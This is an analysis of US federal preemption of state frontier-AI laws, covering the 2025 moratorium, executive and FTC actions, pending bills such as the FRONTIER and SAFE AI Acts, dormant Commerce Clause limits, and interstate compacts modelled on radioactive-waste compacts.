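A federal rule can also be a minimum (a "floor") or a maximum (a "ceiling"). The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state can require employers to pay more. Federal law on medical devices is a ceiling because it bars states from imposing requirements that differ from the federal ones. If Congress gave frontier developers ten days to report a serious incident, a floor would displace California's 15-day deadline but leave the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, while a ceiling would displace all three. A company that wants a single national deadline would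 therefore gain much less from a floor.

### What the president can do alone

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. A state whose AI rules count as "onerous" also loses eligibility for some of the money in a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

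The order itself did not displace any state law. An executive order tells federal officials what to do, and Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* describes this one as "a statement of intent, not a statute". A president can displace state law only with power from Congress or the Constitution, and Congress has given the president no general power over state AI laws. States therefore have to keep enforcing their laws unless a court or their own legislature stops them. Political pressure and the threat to broadband money can still influence a legislature. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the administration pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

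On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Agencies can sometimes displace state law through binding regulations that Congress has authorised them to make, but a policy statement mainly announces how an agency reads the law. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law in question.

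The courts have not settled much either. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before any court ruled on its legality. xAI, which had sued over that act, also challenged a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the California law because xAI had not shown it would probably win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). That case rests on free speech, property and due process, and xAI has appealed, IAPP reports.

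In Minnesota, xAI sued over a ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to suspend the ban and did not decide the free-speech question. But a federal appeals court put the ban on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. No court in these cases has ruled that federal law displaces a state AI law.

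A free-speech ruling could do more lasting damage to state coordination than preemption would. If the courts decided that a duty to publish a safety framework violated the First Amendment, neither a compact nor an act of Congress could restore that duty.

The administration has also begun to supervise frontier developers itself. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety accord that AI executives signed with Trump on 29 September. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Neither an accord with companies nor an executive order displaces state law, so from 2028 a developer that hired an auditor for the White House would still need a separate audit for Illinois.

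### From a moratorium to a federal minimum

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state law that singled out AI. The ban would not have replaced those laws with federal rules. In later negotiations, its supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", added exceptions, offered to halve its length and tied it to broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

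Republicans tried again in November with a provision for the annual defence bill, but failed. Bullock explained at the time that a separate bill would need support from both parties, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Republicans would have had to win over seven Democrats, and few Democrats would give up state laws without getting federal rules in return.

The proposals of March 2026 did include some federal rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws while keeping some of the states' consumer-protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. On 20 March the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two Democratic senators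 responded with a bill to repeal the December order, according to the Office of Senator Chris Murphy.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bargain, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its main term would have stopped states from enforcing some AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the draft as covering any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate what happened once a model was deployed. The draft would probably have suspended most of the three frontier laws and left Colorado's law on automated decisions alone. The boundary between development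 and deployment would have caused disputes, because a safety framework covers both how a company trains a model and how it releases one.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the parts on frontier models and narrowed the preemption, Capitol Releases reports. They introduced the resulting FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would keep general laws, rules for deployers and users,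 protections for minors, and states' control over what they buy.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was not yet public. The same day, three other members outlined the SAFE AI Act, which one of them called "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed within two weeks.

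| Proposal | Federal rules | State laws it would displace | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for up to ten years | Defeated |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frontier safety rules, among much else | Laws specifically on model development, for three years | Frontier parts reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Published safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | New duties on developers in the same areas | Under revision |
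| FRONTIER Act, revised | An evaluation scheme, but no binding safety standards | Less protective laws only | Summary published |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before a model's release | No stronger state law | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Binding safety standards and government testing inside companies | No stronger state law | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues call the lack of preemption for stronger state laws a remarkable shift. All three current bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

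A federal ceiling on state AI laws could return. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By October, a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was still far from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control the House after that. But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

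### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption usually begin with an argument about the national market. Frazier and Thierer, for example, object that one state's rule can change the product everyone gets. Bullock largely accepts this for frontier models and thinks the federal government would ideally be their main regulator.

Security is another argument for preemption. Federal agencies know far more than any state about foreign spies trying to steal models, or about how close a model is to helping someone build a biological weapon. A state that wrote its own tests for these dangers might duplicate the federal work or do it badly. This is a strong reason for federal testing but a weaker one for displacing state reporting duties, because a state emergency office also needs to know about an incident that could injure its residents.

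The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that a patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups most because they cannot afford large legal teams. It wants Congress to regulate how companies develop models and leave states to punish harmful uses. But start-ups mainly face state laws on chatbots and automated decisions, and both versions of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have left most of those laws in force. Preemption narrow enough to attract Democrats might therefore do little for the small companies it is supposed to help.

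The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Those assumptions have to be strong to produce such a large benefit, because most of the state laws passed in 2025 put no direct duties on AI companies.

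### The case for keeping state laws

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, bases his case on history. Cities regulated electric power at first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935 Congress put wholesale sales across state lines under federal regulation and left local retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, when a power station could serve only customers within a few miles. If Congress had barred states from regulating electricity then, federal officials might have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

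Bullock therefore argues that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law, and only after it has decided on federal rules for the same subject. For example, a federal law protecting AI whistleblowers could displace state whistleblower laws for AI companies but should not displace state rules on driverless cars. Bullock concedes that early state rules can also be mistaken and hard to remove later. In late 2025, he thought this risk was small because the state laws then in effect imposed no significant burdens, but Illinois has since added its yearly audit. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) applied the same reasoning to the June draft. He judged it the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but harmful overall because it displaced too much state law.

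State officials from both parties have opposed preempting state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. Forty attorneys general signed a letter to Congress against the moratorium in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors urged the Senate to drop it the next month. They were defending state power, but many also want federal rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

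Eight days earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), had written to Senate leaders with groups as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The groups asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to set stricter rules, and warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

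If a federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose the federal law required an audit every two years by a government-chosen auditor. Illinois requires one every year, but the developer chooses the auditor. A developer could reasonably call the Illinois rule weaker, and Illinois could reasonably call it stronger. Congress could reduce such disputes by comparing laws duty by duty and naming an agency to make the first decision.

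### The dormant Commerce Clause

Opponents can challenge a state AI law in court even if Congress never acts. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and the courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

A law that favours local companies over outsiders is usually invalid. A law that treats both alike is valid under the Supreme Court's test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The three frontier laws treat a developer in Texas the same as one in California, so opponents would have to rely mainly on the argument about burdens, which is harder to win.

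The Supreme Court made that argument harder still in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Almost all of California's pork comes from other states, so the costs fell mostly on farmers in states such as Iowa. The Court rejected the producers' theory that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. Their claim that the law placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce also failed, though the justices disagreed about why.

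AI developers would make a similar complaint about having to follow California's rules everywhere. *Ross* suggests that this complaint would fail without proof of a heavy burden, and having to publish a document or send a short report is probably a light burden. A state order blocking a model's release would be much easier to challenge. So would a compact that accepted audits only from firms based in member states, because it would discriminate against auditors elsewhere.

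Congress can remove this risk. The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, so Congress can authorize state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, as it did for the regional banking laws in *Northeast Bancorp*. In *Intake Water Co. v. Yellowstone River Compact Commission* (1985), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a compact that limited the movement of water out of the river's basin. The court held that Congress's approval protected the compact from a Commerce Clause challenge.

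### What preemption would do to an AI compact

A compact without congressional consent is state law, so federal law can preempt it like any other state statute. Its status as a contract would not protect it, because the Contract Clause restrains states and not Congress.

The effect would depend on what the compact did. Under the June draft, a compact that required developers to publish safety frameworks would probably have had no legal force for three years. The restrictions in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have covered a compact's reporting duty. If "new" in that bill meant later than the federal act, the three existing state laws could have survived while a compact enacted afterwards did not. An agreement between state agencies to share reports they already held would have been at less risk of preemption, because it would have placed no duty on developers.

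Members could also have to pay dues to a commission with little left to do. Drafters should include a clause that suspends the members' obligations to one another if federal law displaces the duties the compact depends on, and another that keeps the remaining parts in force.

A federal floor would leave more room for a compact and might make one more useful. Companies would face the same basic duties in every state, and the differences would come from states that wanted to go further. A compact could help those states agree on additions, such as a 72-hour deadline or a yearly audit.

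### A federal minimum with advance approval

Congress could consent to an AI compact in the same statute that sets the federal minimum. The consent might cover any agreement between two or more states to receive incident reports, recognise one another's audits and investigate developers jointly, as long as no duty under the agreement was weaker than the federal one. States could then join without asking Congress again. Congress gave this kind of advance consent in 1934, when it approved agreements on fighting crime before states had written them.

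If Congress consented to the compact by statute, the compact would have the force of federal law, so a developer could not avoid its 72-hour deadline by citing an older state statute. The consent statute could also authorise the Commerce Department to share test results with the compact's commission, which a compact alone cannot do. If the commission can make rules, Congress should state that its consent covers them, because the insurance commission has had to argue that its own standards have federal force.

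States would give up some control in return. Congress could attach conditions they disliked, such as barring them from blocking a model's release, and federal courts would have the final say on what the compact meant. If Congress consented in vague terms, for example to compacts on "AI safety", a court might have to decide whether that covered chatbots for children or only catastrophic risks.

### The test case: radioactive waste

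Congress has already tried a similar combination for low-level radioactive waste, which includes contaminated gloves, filters and tools from hospitals, laboratories and power plants. In 1979 only three sites, in South Carolina, Nevada and Washington State, accepted this waste. Nevada and Washington temporarily closed their sites that year, and South Carolina announced it would halve the amount it took.

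Congress responded in 1980 with a law that made each state responsible for its own waste and encouraged states to build regional sites through compacts. Starting in 1986, a compact that had Congress's consent could refuse waste from outside its region. This power was valuable because the Supreme Court had held in *City of Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978) that a state could not simply ban other states' waste, so only Congress could grant it.

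By the end of 1985 no new site was ready. Congress approved seven compacts but gave states without a site seven more years to use the existing three, and it added three kinds of pressure:

- **Money.** States with sites could charge extra for outside waste. A quarter of the extra charges went into a federal fund that paid states for meeting deadlines.
- **Access.** States that missed deadlines faced higher charges and could eventually lose the use of the sites.
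- **Ownership.** A state that still had no way to dispose of its waste by 1996 would have to take ownership of it when the producer asked, or pay for any resulting damage.

New York did not join a compact and planned its own site, but residents of the two counties it was considering opposed the plan. The state and the counties sued. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the payments and the limits on access but struck down the ownership rule by six votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that Congress cannot "commandeer" a state by ordering it to regulate in a particular way. The rule made New York choose between regulating as Congress instructed and taking ownership of the waste, and Congress had no power to impose either.

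More than 40 states eventually joined ten compacts, but only one new disposal site has opened under them, in Andrews County, Texas, in 2012. A site in Utah, developed outside the compact system, takes much of the country's least dangerous waste. The General Accounting Office, the auditor for Congress, found in 1999 that states had spent about $600 million without completing a new site.

Two of the failures ended in court. Nebraska had agreed to host a site for its compact but refused to license it in 1998. A federal judge found that the state had acted in bad faith, and Nebraska later settled for $141 million. North Carolina took about $80 million from its compact's commission to develop a site, stopped work and left the compact in 1999. The commission demanded the money back with a penalty, but in *Alabama v. North Carolina* (2010) the Supreme Court held that the compact, though approved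 by Congress, gave the commission no power to impose monetary sanctions.

The waste compacts failed mainly because each needed one member to accept a facility that its neighbours wanted and its own residents feared. Most AI compacts would not have this problem. An office for incident reports could be anywhere, and no town would organise against it. A compact that asked one state to do expensive work for the others, such as testing every new model, would be more like the waste compacts. Such a compact should specify who pays, what happens if the host stops work, and how much the host must repay.

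One worry about advance approval is that Congress may be unable to withdraw its consent. The waste laws addressed this by requiring each compact to let Congress withdraw consent by law every five years. A similar term would suit AI, since a compact that looked sensible in 2027 might fit the technology badly by 2032.

*New York v. United States* also limits how Congress could promote an AI compact. Congress could not order Ohio to join one or make California's emergency office enforce federal reporting rules. It could offer money or give states a choice between meeting a federal standard in their own regulations and letting federal rules displace them, which O'Connor's opinion expressly allowed. Congress could therefore allow stricter frontier rules only in states that joined a compact making those rules uniform among its members. Developers would face at most two sets of rules, the federal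 one and the compact's. California would probably resist, because its legislature would lose the freedom to pass stricter rules than the compact's.
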